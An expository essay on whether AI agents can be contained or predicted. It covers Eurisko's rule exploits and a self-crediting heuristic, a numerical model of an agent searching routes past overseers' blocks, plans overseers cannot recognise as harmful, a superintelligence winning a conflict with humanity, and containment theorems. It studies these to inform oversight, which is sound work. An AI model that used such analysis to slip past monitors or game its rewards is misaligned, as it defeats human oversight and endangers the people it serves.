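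Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned the argument's importance more than its logic. In a comment on the page, he agreed that a system built to maximise one thing, with ad hoc penalties for bad solutions, looks "totally doomed", so he didn't expect anyone reasonable to build one. He argued that if people can't explicitly define what they want, they have to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. He suspected that when other researchers dismiss problems like this one, they often mean that any design with such a problem would be unworkable anyway.

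Yudkowsky replied that the real disagreement might be about whether advanced agents will choose actions for their consequences or maximise anything over a rich space. He thought they would, even "approval agents", which he took Christiano to have in mind, once somebody worked out the details. He also said he would edit the page to clarify that the problem comes from maximising in a rich domain where people can't specify their values exactly.

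Christiano is surely right that nobody should build the happiness machine, which is the easiest design to criticize. His reply applies less well to designs that have the same structure but no written penalties. For example, an agent that plans towards a goal and is told not to delete files or contact customers still has a goal with a list of exceptions. Whether it looks for a way around the exceptions depends on how it chooses its actions, which its overseers may not know.

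### Eurisko and the rule changes

Something like this happened in a wargame tournament in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had written a program called Eurisko to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. His paper *EURISKO* (1983) describes how he used the program to design fleets for Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction game in which players spend a trillion credits on warships. The game had more than a hundred pages of rules, and its designers had modelled it on a computer and were convinced that the best fleet was about 20 enormous ships.

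Lenat started Eurisko with a fleet of that kind. The program changed the designs, simulated battles between the results and turned whatever distinguished the winners into new design rules. After many battles it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with small missile weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, an opponent's 20 ships sank about 15 of Eurisko's and lost about 5, which left the opponent with 15 ships against 81. A few rounds later the opponent had none.

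Some of the designs depended on quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 people, which was still enough. It also found that a tiny, very agile ship was practically impossible to hit. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if he were losing, he could leave this ship alone at the front, repair all the others behind it and start the battle again. The opponent surrendered without fighting.

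The organisers then changed the rules. Housman (1982) proposed fifteen changes in a draft, *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*. Missiles would have weight, a lucky roll would always hit a fighter, and nobody could repair ships during a tournament game. The draft doesn't mention Eurisko, and some proposals concern other players' tricks, such as using robot pilots to get around a limit on pilots. Other readers noted possible new problems. One, commenting on a proposal to let ships concentrate their fire, worried that players could hide huge vessels between two small fighters.

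For the 1982 tournament, Lenat set Eurisko to work on the new rules. Many of its best designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general lessons about the game still applied, including one that favoured solutions close to an extreme. This time most of the fleet was very fast and had no armour. It won again, and the last opponent again resigned without firing a shot. The new rules had also created new loopholes, such as allowing a damaged ship to fire on itself and sink so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

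Eurisko's second fleet was almost the reverse of its first, so it wasn't strictly the nearest unblocked strategy, although the program was still searching for weaknesses after the rules changed. A better example of such a strategy arose inside the program, which scored each of its rules of thumb for usefulness. One new rule quickly earned nearly the highest score possible. Lenat investigated and found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. He found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code.

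There are reasons not to read too much into Eurisko's victories. Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of computing, discarding rules he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked, and he gave himself 60% of the credit. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a forum post, suggests that the wins may have had more to do with the game than with Eurisko, since any program that simulated enough battles might have found a winning fleet. A commenter adds that Lenat was playing to win against people who had mostly come to role-play.

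These points make Eurisko less impressive as artificial intelligence, but they are not much comfort to overseers. If an ordinary search could have done the same, getting past a long and carefully modelled set of rules didn't require a superior mind. Lenat thought Eurisko even benefited from its lack of common sense. Human players designed fleets by analogy with real warfare, whereas the program had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. The game's rules were also complete and in print, and overseers have far less information than that in the real world.

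### A thousand harmful routes

An example with invented numbers illustrates why a nearly complete list can give so little protection. Suppose 1,000 routes lead to some harmful result, and overseers foresee and block 990 of them. An agent that picked a route at random would pick an unforeseen one only 1% of the time.

Now suppose the agent wants the harmful result, or something the result would help it get, and searches for a route. It examines each route with probability 0.3. Its chance of missing any particular open route is 0.7, and its chance of missing all ten is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or just under 3%, so it finds at least one about 97% of the time.

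Blocking more routes lowers the agent's chances slowly at first. If the overseers find and block five of the ten remaining routes, the agent still succeeds 83% of the time. Even with one route open, it succeeds 30% of the time. With ten routes open, its chances of success stay below 5% only if its probability of examining each route is about 0.5% or less.

The 97% figure depends on the agent's chance of finding each route being unaffected by whether it finds the others. If all ten rely on the same trick, so that the agent notices either all of them or none, the figure falls to 30%. An agent that has learned mostly from human writing may also share some of its overseers' blind spots, in which case the routes they missed are the ones it is most likely to miss.

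The illustration also assumes that all 990 blocks hold and that nobody intervenes during the search. On average, the agent examines about 297 blocked routes and three open ones. If it has to try a route to examine it, it will run into hundreds of blocks, and any overseer who is paying attention should notice. But if it can examine routes just by thinking about them, the overseers may see nothing until it acts.

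The most important assumption is that the agent is looking for the harmful result at all. An agent with no use for that result has no reason to go through the thousand routes, so the 97% doesn't apply to it.

### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky's remedy, the Omni Test, starts from that last assumption. It imagines that the AI is omniscient and omnipotent, to find where a design depends on the agent not knowing something or not having some option. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* says that guesses about such limits should not be "load-bearing". If an agent would do harm as soon as it discovered an eleventh route, its builders should treat that as a bug now, even if they don't expect it to find one.

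Arbital compares this to rocket software that would crash and make the engines explode if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the software even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, because a correct program shouldn't blow up the rocket under any circumstances. Engineers don't treat every limit this way, though. They design a bridge to carry the heaviest traffic they expect, plus a margin, and don't consider it defective even though an infinitely heavy lorry would break it. The stricter standard makes more sense for an agent that, unlike traffic, might be searching for a way past its safeguards. Arbital counts the search itself as a bug, even when overseers are confident that it will find nothing.

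The test changes what builders ask of the agent. If programmers plan to watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button when they see one, they are assuming that no gain will happen faster than they can react. A design that aimed to pass the test would have the AI itself detect any unapproved new ability and pause until someone approved it. The programmers could still estimate the AI's abilities and put its computer inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, but the cage would be a backup in case the design failed.

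Christiano thought the test might be too demanding. He asked whether an AI with many parts must stay safe even if one part became omniscient and the others, including any meant to check it, did not. He called this "pretty ambitious" and doubted that large differences in power would arise without the AI systems noticing. He also thought people could say fairly precisely how small the differences needed to be. Yudkowsky answered that a system should detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, then limit the part that is ahead or shut down safely.

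If Christiano is right that people can measure the gap and show that it is safe, relying on a limit is no more reckless than building a bridge. Yudkowsky's answer also depends on the detector working when one part of the system has become much cleverer than the rest. The test is more useful for finding hidden assumptions than as a condition builders could show they had fully met.

### Permitting instead of forbidding

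Given the failure of prohibitions, Arbital recommends that overseers let an agent do only what they have approved, rather than anything they haven't forbidden. Computer security makes the same distinction between a whitelist, which names the only programs that may run, and a blacklist, which names those that may not. Only a whitelist blocks new options by default.

In the earlier illustration, a whitelist would block the ten unforeseen routes as well as the other 990, because the overseers wouldn't have approved any of them. It would also block useful options. Suppose the same agent has 500 good ways of doing its job, and the overseers know and approve 50. The agent loses the other 450, including every good idea the overseers hadn't already had. Those ideas may be why they wanted a capable agent.

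Overseers can't approve every action one at a time, so they have to approve categories, which can include actions they didn't foresee. "Sending email" covers both confirming a meeting and bribing a referee. Arbital therefore recommends conservative categories, which stay close to the examples that people have actually approved. An agent with permission to confirm meetings might then have to ask before rescheduling one. Narrow categories make surprises less likely but lead to more requests for approval, and overseers who get fifty requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

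The agent could recover some of the lost usefulness by proposing a new plan and waiting for approval. The overseers wouldn't have to think of the plan themselves, but they would have to judge whether it was safe. Waiting will also slow the agent down, so a company whose competitors use blacklists will be under pressure to widen its categories. If it widens them without examining what they now include, it will again be relying on a guess about what the agent won't think of.

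## Plans that overseers would not recognise as working

Overseers may lack the facts they need to judge an agent's plan, even when the agent submits it for approval. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that people don't and can use them to devise strategies that people wouldn't recognise in advance as successful.

### The air conditioner

His example is somebody in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. They might think of running cold river water over surfaces indoors, and if they didn't, they would see why it would work as soon as a neighbour suggested it. A visitor might instead show them the blueprint of an air conditioner. A liquid evaporates at low pressure in a coil inside the house and takes heat from the air. A compressor squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the air outdoors. The vapour then gives off heat outside and turns back into liquid.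 A valve lowers the pressure, which cools the liquid, and the cycle repeats.

Someone who doesn't know about electricity or how pressure affects temperature would see the blueprint of a cooling machine as a drawing of a pump attached to a loop of pipe. Even if they had drawn the exact blueprint by accident, they would have had no reason to build it. If they touched the hot compressor of a working machine, they might well conclude that it was a heater.

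With the ordinary kind of uncontainability, people fail to think of an option but may be able to judge it once they see it. A chess novice would never find a fifteen-move winning plan, but can play through it on a board and see the checkmate, because the rules of chess are all they need to follow it. But the householder could study the blueprint for years without seeing that it would work, because it doesn't include the necessary facts about pressure and temperature.

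An overseer who wrongly expects a plan to fail may reject a good idea, but then loses only its benefit. Approving a dangerous plan because it seems to do nothing is worse. In the earlier example of an AI that imitates a phone signal by reading and writing memory, a reviewer who didn't know that memory chips can transmit would see only pointless reads and writes.

Yudkowsky adds the condition that nobody runs the air conditioner or explains how it works. Either a demonstration or an explanation would help the householder, but a demonstration may reveal only the effect people are looking for. In the 1930s, anyone could feel that refrigerators using the new CFC gases were cold, but chemists didn't work out until the 1970s that escaping CFCs would damage the ozone layer. A demonstration is also no use for a plan that does its harm the first time anyone tries it.

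Explaining something works only if the listener is able to understand it. The householder could probably learn the physics with a patient teacher, but a chimpanzee couldn't. It is an open question whether a superintelligence might know things that people couldn't understand even with a patient teacher.

### Reasons to expect it and reasons to doubt it

One reason to expect strong uncontainability is that people only partly understand some of the domains an agent might act in. Human psychology is complicated, and the weaknesses discovered in it were often surprising. For example, casinos profit because unpredictable rewards can keep people playing longer than regular ones. Overseers have the same psychology as everybody else, so a message to them could be part of a plan without their realising it. This is a good reason to think some weaknesses remain undiscovered, but it doesn't show that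 a particular agent will find them.

The other reason is historical. People in the tenth century couldn't have put bounds on what people in the twentieth would do, even though their brains were much the same. For most practical problems, the best solution using all of modern science and technology is arguably one that no tenth-century expert could verify. It would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws of the universe.

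But the twentieth century's advantage came from centuries of experiments and better instruments, not from better brains. The comparison therefore supports the claim that an agent with more knowledge would be strongly uncontainable. It is weaker evidence that a more intelligent agent would acquire such knowledge without similar work. Titotal's point about falling apples, that deduction needs suitable observations, applies here too.

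Uncontainability is relative to the observer, so an agent doesn't need to discover new physics to produce a plan that its overseers wouldn't recognise as working. It only has to know something they don't. A software engineer who reviews a plan that draws on chemistry, tax law and radio probably knows too little about at least one of those subjects to see why the plan would work. The engineer can ask a chemist about the chemistry, but no expert can help when the plan depends on a fact that no human knows.

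People understand some domains well enough to rule out certain results. A lead atom has 82 protons and a gold atom has 79, and ordinary chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the number of protons. Chemists have measured the rules of these reactions precisely and know the underlying physics, so they can be confident that even an arbitrarily clever agent won't turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. Medieval alchemists knew neither the rules nor the physics, which led them to overestimate what was possible as well as underestimate it, and many thought lead could be turned into gold.

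An overseer can use chemistry to reject a plan to make gold in a saucepan, but can't conclude that the agent will never have any gold. The agent could buy some, and physicists have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold in particle accelerators.

There is also an astronomical argument against extreme powers. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. If physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places nobody had visited before, civilisations from much further away could have reached us, and their absence would be even harder to explain. This is some evidence that such travel is impossible, however intelligent the traveller.

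The evidence is weak because there may be no other civilisations to visit us. Suppose someone gives faster-than-light travel a 10% chance of being possible, and thinks that if it is possible, there is a 50% chance we would have had visitors by now. Having seen none, they should lower the 10% to about 5%. The argument also covers only powers that would be noticeable across space, which excludes an agent's ability to persuade any guard on Earth to let it past.

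### Forecasts that fail after ten days

Chaos sets a limit on prediction that more intelligence can't remove. Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why a superintelligence might not do much better than people at a task. People may already do the task almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or it may be so hard that nobody can do it well. They put many predictions about chaotic systems in the second group.

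A simple model helps explain why weather simulations do worse than a guess based on local climate records after ten days. An initial error *e* grows to *e* × exp(*λt*) after time *t*, where *λ* measures how quickly errors grow. If a forecast remains useful until its error reaches *E*, it lasts for (1/*λ*) ln(*E*/*e*). Because of the logarithm, even much more precise measurement extends the forecast only a little. Heninger and Johnson add that quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from reducing the initial error to zero.

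A superintelligence could be better than people at predicting the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often something happens, even if it couldn't predict when. But in more complicated kinds of chaos, the statistics also change unpredictably. It is also unclear how far this applies to human behaviour. Individual neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic remains unsettled.

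One commenter replied that people forecast the weather but also find ways of handling whatever weather comes. For example, nobody can forecast the outdoor temperature at noon a month from now, but an air conditioner's thermostat can keep a room at 21 degrees by measuring the temperature and correcting it. Similarly, an expert pinball player keeps the ball where it is easy to control and avoids the more chaotic parts of the table.

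Another commenter argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, since a tiny push can eventually have a large effect. Others answered that steering it requires knowing the system's state precisely enough to predict the effect of each push, and making constant corrections. Someone much less intelligent could cancel the pushes by reacting faster. One commenter suggested that if an AI could influence a person only through continual intervention, a nature retreat might clear the person's mind.

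The chaos objection holds against long plans that depend on exact details and allow no corrections along the way. Overseers can also make use of it by cutting off an agent's contact with a person, or by choosing at random when to inspect the agent. But it applies much less to goals that an agent can reach by measuring and correcting, which include much of what people build machines to do. Limits on prediction also don't help overseers recognise the plans that are possible within those limits. The air conditioner would have baffled the householder even though it requires far less prediction than the limits allow.

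### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

If people can learn what a superior system knows, overseers could learn the facts or ideas they need to judge its plans. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, had become superhuman by playing against itself, without studying human games.

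The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's internal activations, the numbers its neural network computes as it considers a position. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and one that it rated lower. They then looked for the simplest direction *v* in which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step:

minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> subject to *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> for every step *t*

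Here *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> are the activations at step *t* of the better and worse lines. Minimising ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, tends to set most of them to zero. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, such as losing a piece.

They discarded 97.6% of the candidate concepts because they couldn't teach them to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't consistently represent those concepts better than human games did. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both steps.

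Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied three or four of these concepts each. They tried some puzzles unaided, looked at AlphaZero's solutions to them, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or descriptions for the concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The largest improvement was from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before seeing the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

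One puzzle shows what they had been missing. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The extra move looks wasted, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. This let White give up a queen a few moves later and still be better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

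Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some concepts, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to separate this encouragement from learning the concepts. The researchers also found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

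We also can't infer from the results how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already removed the concepts they couldn't teach to another program. And the pupils were among the best players in the world, while few overseers will be that skilled in the fields they oversee.

Go players have had longer to learn from machines. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the outcome in each part of the board depended on the others in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence began to rise around 2008, when Go programs were improving but still weaker than top professionals. It rose sharply after AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat a top professional in 2016, and human games became more like those of the engines. But people's error rates rise as fights accumulate,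 while the engines' rates seem to stay low. Professionals may have learned to enter complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as machines do.

People can also pass on what they learn. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), successive generations of participants learned a task from one another, and in half of the 30 populations the first learners could also learn from machine players. Nine of those 15 populations consistently scored above a threshold that indicated the best strategy. Only one of the 15 all-human populations reached it, and only temporarily. The populations with machine teachers were still ahead in the fourth generation.

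### Detectors, eyes and scans

Chess differs from the air conditioner because the grandmasters knew every rule that AlphaZero did, so in principle they could have worked out everything it had learned. Outside games, a system may also learn regularities in nature that nobody knows.

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program that searched for new arrangements of lasers and mirrors. It found 50 designs that a simulator rated above an optimised version of the best human design, and the physicists explained three of them in detail. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari said that if his students had brought him such a design, he would have told them, "No, no, that's ridiculous." His team needed months to understand it. The program had added a three-kilometre ring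 for the light to circulate in, which probably relies on a theory that Russian physicists had developed decades earlier and nobody had tried in an experiment.

Krenn had a similar experience with a program's design for entangling particles that had never interacted. He was convinced it was wrong, but his team's mathematical analysis confirmed the design, and physicists in China later built the experiment and found that it worked.

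In both cases the physicists at first failed to recognise a plan that worked, although the physics behind it was known. They could accept the detector designs before understanding them because they trusted the simulator, which gives some reason to hope that checking a plan is easier than finding it. But the simulator's score missed some problems. When the simulator tested a design at too few frequencies, the program placed narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. The original score also left out thermal noise, which was unacceptable in some of the simplified designs, so Krenn and colleagues had to optimise them again. They spotted these problems because they knew what a real detector has to cope with.

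Some medical examples are closer to the air conditioner, because the machine picks up a pattern that experts can't see. Ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina any better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, but neural networks can. Given one image from a man and one from a woman, an earlier network trained on nearly 1.8 million images could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Researchers can easily check these answers against each patient's known sex, but they couldn't do the same for a network that predicted something nobody had recorded.

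Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, tried to turn this kind of hidden knowledge into something doctors could examine. They took medical AI models trained on scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and broke the models' internal activity into separate features. Of 4,285 features, 397 predicted at least one of 141 later illnesses, giving 4,463 links between features and illnesses. About 69% of the links held up in new patients from the original site and 74% at a second site. A third site could test only the links from scans and reports, and about 55% of those held up.

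Nearly half of the high-risk features from scans didn't appear consistently in the radiologists' reports. The radiologists may have overlooked them, or seen them and not thought them worth writing down. Holland and colleagues also caution that some links may reflect how hospitals work rather than the course of a disease.

Other attempts to extract scientific knowledge from AI models have had mixed results. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports promising work on models of proteins but less success with models of single cells, and notes that these methods explain the model rather than the world. If a model has learned something false, people may learn it too. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) examines how a general model of single cells represents the development of blood cells. It claims that its algorithm is the first competitive one extracted from such a model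 in this way, which suggests that the field is very new. One of the field's remaining limits, according to *AI for Biologists* (2026), is that models contain knowledge that current analysis cannot reach.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes testing whether people have learned something from a machine by checking whether they can solve problems or make predictions that they couldn't before. In one experiment it describes, participants couldn't reliably work out a concept from examples, but they could apply a program's definition of it to new cases. Overseers could test themselves in the same way before relying on an agent's explanation of its plan.

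Passing the test would show that the explanation was useful, but not that it was complete. In the chess study, researchers chose what to teach, and AlphaZero had no goal that depended on what the grandmasters believed. But an agent that explains its own plan can choose which facts to include. A householder who had just learned how pressure affects temperature could correctly predict that the air conditioner would cool the house without thinking to ask what happens when the gas escapes.

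## The view that results can be predicted when actions cannot

Someone who can't follow the blueprint of an air conditioner can still predict that it will cool the house, if they know that a skilled designer drew it for that purpose. Similarly, overseers who can predict where an agent's actions will lead may not need to list the actions. Arbital supports part of this view, because Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a capable agent's next action but more sure of the result it will reach. Arbital also explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds greater than their own.

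### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its next move, but they knew it would try to win because they had written the procedure that scored positions and chose between moves. They could still reason about its moves, since it would play whichever one its search rated highest. According to Arbital, anyone who approves the design of a more capable agent has to reason this way.

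Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to illustrate the difference between predicting moves and predicting results. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a spectator who knows little about chess gives each a 5% chance. Her forecast is vague but perfectly calibrated, because Deep Blue will play exactly one of every 20 moves she has rated. RandomBlue chooses its move by rolling a 20-sided die, so the same forecast is equally well calibrated for RandomBlue.

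She should still expect the two games to end very differently. If half the legal moves in every position are sound, RandomBlue will play ten sound moves in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, while Deep Blue will do it almost every time. Her forecasts for single moves therefore leave out something she believes about the whole game. A reasoner with unlimited computing power wouldn't have this gap, because it could calculate exactly what Deep Blue would play.

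When every move has the same odds, no move is more surprising than any other, but a club player would think some moves more likely than others. Suppose he gives a 40% chance to recapturing a knight and a 1% chance to leaving a rook where a pawn can take it. He thinks the machine would win 60% of games after the recapture and only 20% after the rook move. This time RandomBlue picks its moves at random with the probabilities he assigned. If it leaves the rook to be taken, he should take it and expect to win.

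If Deep Blue makes the same move, he should worry. Deep Blue preferred the rook move to the recapture. He may have overrated the recapture, but Deep Blue also preferred the rook move to every other move on the board, so it is probably much better than it looks. He should now put Deep Blue's chances above 60%. The move was equally unlikely from both players, and he draws opposite conclusions only because he believes Deep Blue chooses well and is trying to win.

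### Knowing what the agent aims at

The club player could conclude much less without believing that Deep Blue was trying to win, since a strong program that was trying to lose would also leave its rook to be taken. Overseers who want to predict an agent's results therefore have to establish its aim. They don't have to list its actions, but establishing its aim may be no easier.

Deep Blue's programmers had the advantage of writing its goal themselves, whereas nobody writes a modern AI model's goals that way. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes training as slightly adjusting billions of numbers according to whether they made the correct output more or less likely, then repeating this billions of times. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant, which a gardener can do without knowing much about DNA.

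They also argue that training shapes an AI's goals only indirectly. Evolution favoured people who found energy-rich food, and humans evolved a taste for sugar as a result. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. An observer of early humans might have concluded that they wanted calories, and would have predicted what people ate quite well until artificial sweeteners were invented.

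Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from its past effects. If one short description fits everything the agent has brought about, people can guess that it describes the agent's goal and expect similar results in future. Sometimes they can recognise good design without knowing its purpose. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that the cables carried power efficiently, whatever the power was for. But past results can fit several goals, such as getting sugar and getting calories, and these goals may lead to different results only in situations that haven't arisen yet.

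Even overseers who are right about an agent's goal can predict only the part of the result that the goal describes. For example, a prediction that an agent will win at chess would still come true if the agent drugged its opponent. Yampolskiy observes that most paths to any desirable state of the world are unsafe, usually because of side effects. Overseers who rely on predicting results must therefore know both whether the agent will succeed and how it treats everything outside its task.

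### Predicting defeat without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. They can't say which strategy the AI would use or what technology it would invent, but they are as confident that it would win as they are that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, would beat any human. They call the details of such a conflict "hard calls" and its result an "easy call". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their comparison that nobody can calculate the exact path a melting ice cube will take, but anyone can predict that it will melt. Their book also tells a story of how disaster might happen, though the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that they offer it only as an example.

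This is a fair answer to people who dismiss the danger because nobody can explain how the AI would win. A novice can't explain how Stockfish will win either. But people trust the predictions about ice and Stockfish largely because they have seen ice melt and Stockfish win many times. Nobody has seen a superintelligence fight humanity, so the prediction that it would win has to rest on the advantages that Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have, such as thinking faster, working round the clock and copying itself almost instantly.

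Quirk thinks the ice cube analogy is a good starting point but objects that it suggests the certainty of a natural law. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that chess is a poor model for a conflict between humans and AI, because large social systems may be too complex for anyone to control perfectly. Like the objection from chaos, this argument applies only to plans that require perfect control.

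The result also depends on where each side starts. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates AlphaZero's chess rating at about 3500, a grandmaster's at about 2500, and the value of each pawn at 200 rating points. Without its queen, AlphaZero would drop to about 1500, and by the standard rating formula the grandmaster would be expected to score over 99% against it. In practice, the effects of handicaps may not add up so simply. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* reports that another engine, Komodo, beat the leading grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 despite starting two pawns down.

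In a conflict with an AI, humanity would start with the power stations, factories and armies, while the AI would start with whatever access people had given it. This handicap could be small, like a missing pawn in chess, or large, like a missing queen, depending on what the AI could do with that access. If the AI is uncontainable, people can't put firm bounds on what it could do. That uncertainty is a good reason not to be sure the AI would lose, but it doesn't justify being sure it would win.

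### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that accurately predicting a superintelligence's actions is impossible, and he compares this result to theorems about what no computer program can do. His proof by contradiction applies the earlier argument about Deep Blue. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

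The proof excludes only predictions that are precise and consistently right. Yampolskiy accepts that people may learn to predict the overall outcome with some statistical certainty, even if they can't predict all the steps. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on systems whose exact behaviour nobody can work out without running them. Researchers can predict some of these systems by describing them more coarsely, much as they can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

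He also quotes two people who expected to be able to predict quite a lot. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought its makers could influence its values, so knowing the makers' values would help people predict what sort of world it would create. Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would at least exclude some futures. Bostrom's method is the same as that of Deep Blue's programmers, and both can give wrong predictions if the makers fail to give the AI the values they intended.

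Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the amount by which an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Flipping a coin that everyone knows is fair causes no Bayesian surprise, because the result doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the coin. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the observer. This can't hold in every domain, since even a superintelligence can't show a competent player anything new in the abstract game of tic-tac-toe.

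Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make 100% safe AI impossible, though people can still strive for safer AI. His proof doesn't establish this. The novice can't predict the chess program's moves but knows that all of them are harmless to the people in the room. To show that perfect safety is impossible, he would also have to show that people can't rule out harmful actions among those they can't predict, which is a claim about uncontainability rather than unpredictability.

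### A theorem about all programs

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) tried to prove something closer to this, namely that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Their proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

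Suppose a procedure called Harm could tell whether any given program is harmful. For any program *T* and input *I*, let HaltHarm be a program that runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful. *T* runs in isolation and hurts nobody, so HaltHarm is harmful exactly when *T* stops. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore show whether *T* stops. Since *T* could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do, so Harm can't exist.

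To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program. A perfect control system would have to block the machine whenever it was going to do harm and let it run otherwise. Since the machine might run any program, the control system would have to decide for every program whether it will do harm, which Harm can't do.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about a particular program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. The builders of an AI could also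 design it not to run arbitrary programs, since it wouldn't need to run them to be better than people at every task people face.

Research on "busy beavers" supports this reply. A busy beaver is the simple computing machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general procedure can identify one. The 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* mentions about 40 five-state machines that people believed would never stop, though no one had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases and proved that the record running time, 47,176,870 steps, was the true maximum. But the difficulty grows very quickly with the number of states. The six-state record holder in the 2016 paper writes more than 10<sup>18267</sup> symbols.

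Formal verification, which means proving that programs behave as intended, has had similar successes. CSER mentions a proof that an operating system was implemented correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these methods work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would have the state of the world as its input. They also allow for approximate methods, which in the best case would judge whether a machine is harmful with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, which few overseers would object to.

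A more serious obstacle is that verification shows only that a program meets a specification, and nobody has an exact specification of what counts as harming people. The theorem assumes that one exists. Developers also train today's AI models rather than writing them in a form that makes proofs easy. CSER accepts that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk. Its reply could apply to an AI built to make proofs possible, but it doesn't make existing models any easier to predict.

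### When the stronger player loses

Go has provided a hard test of the idea that people can at least be confident a superior agent will win. KataGo is a Go program far stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training a second program to beat KataGo in particular, rather than to play Go well. The second program learned to exploit KataGo's misjudgment of groups of stones that form a closed loop. It gets KataGo to build such a loop and then surrounds it, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late.

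This "cyclic" attack worked even when KataGo used up to ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs without help from a computer.

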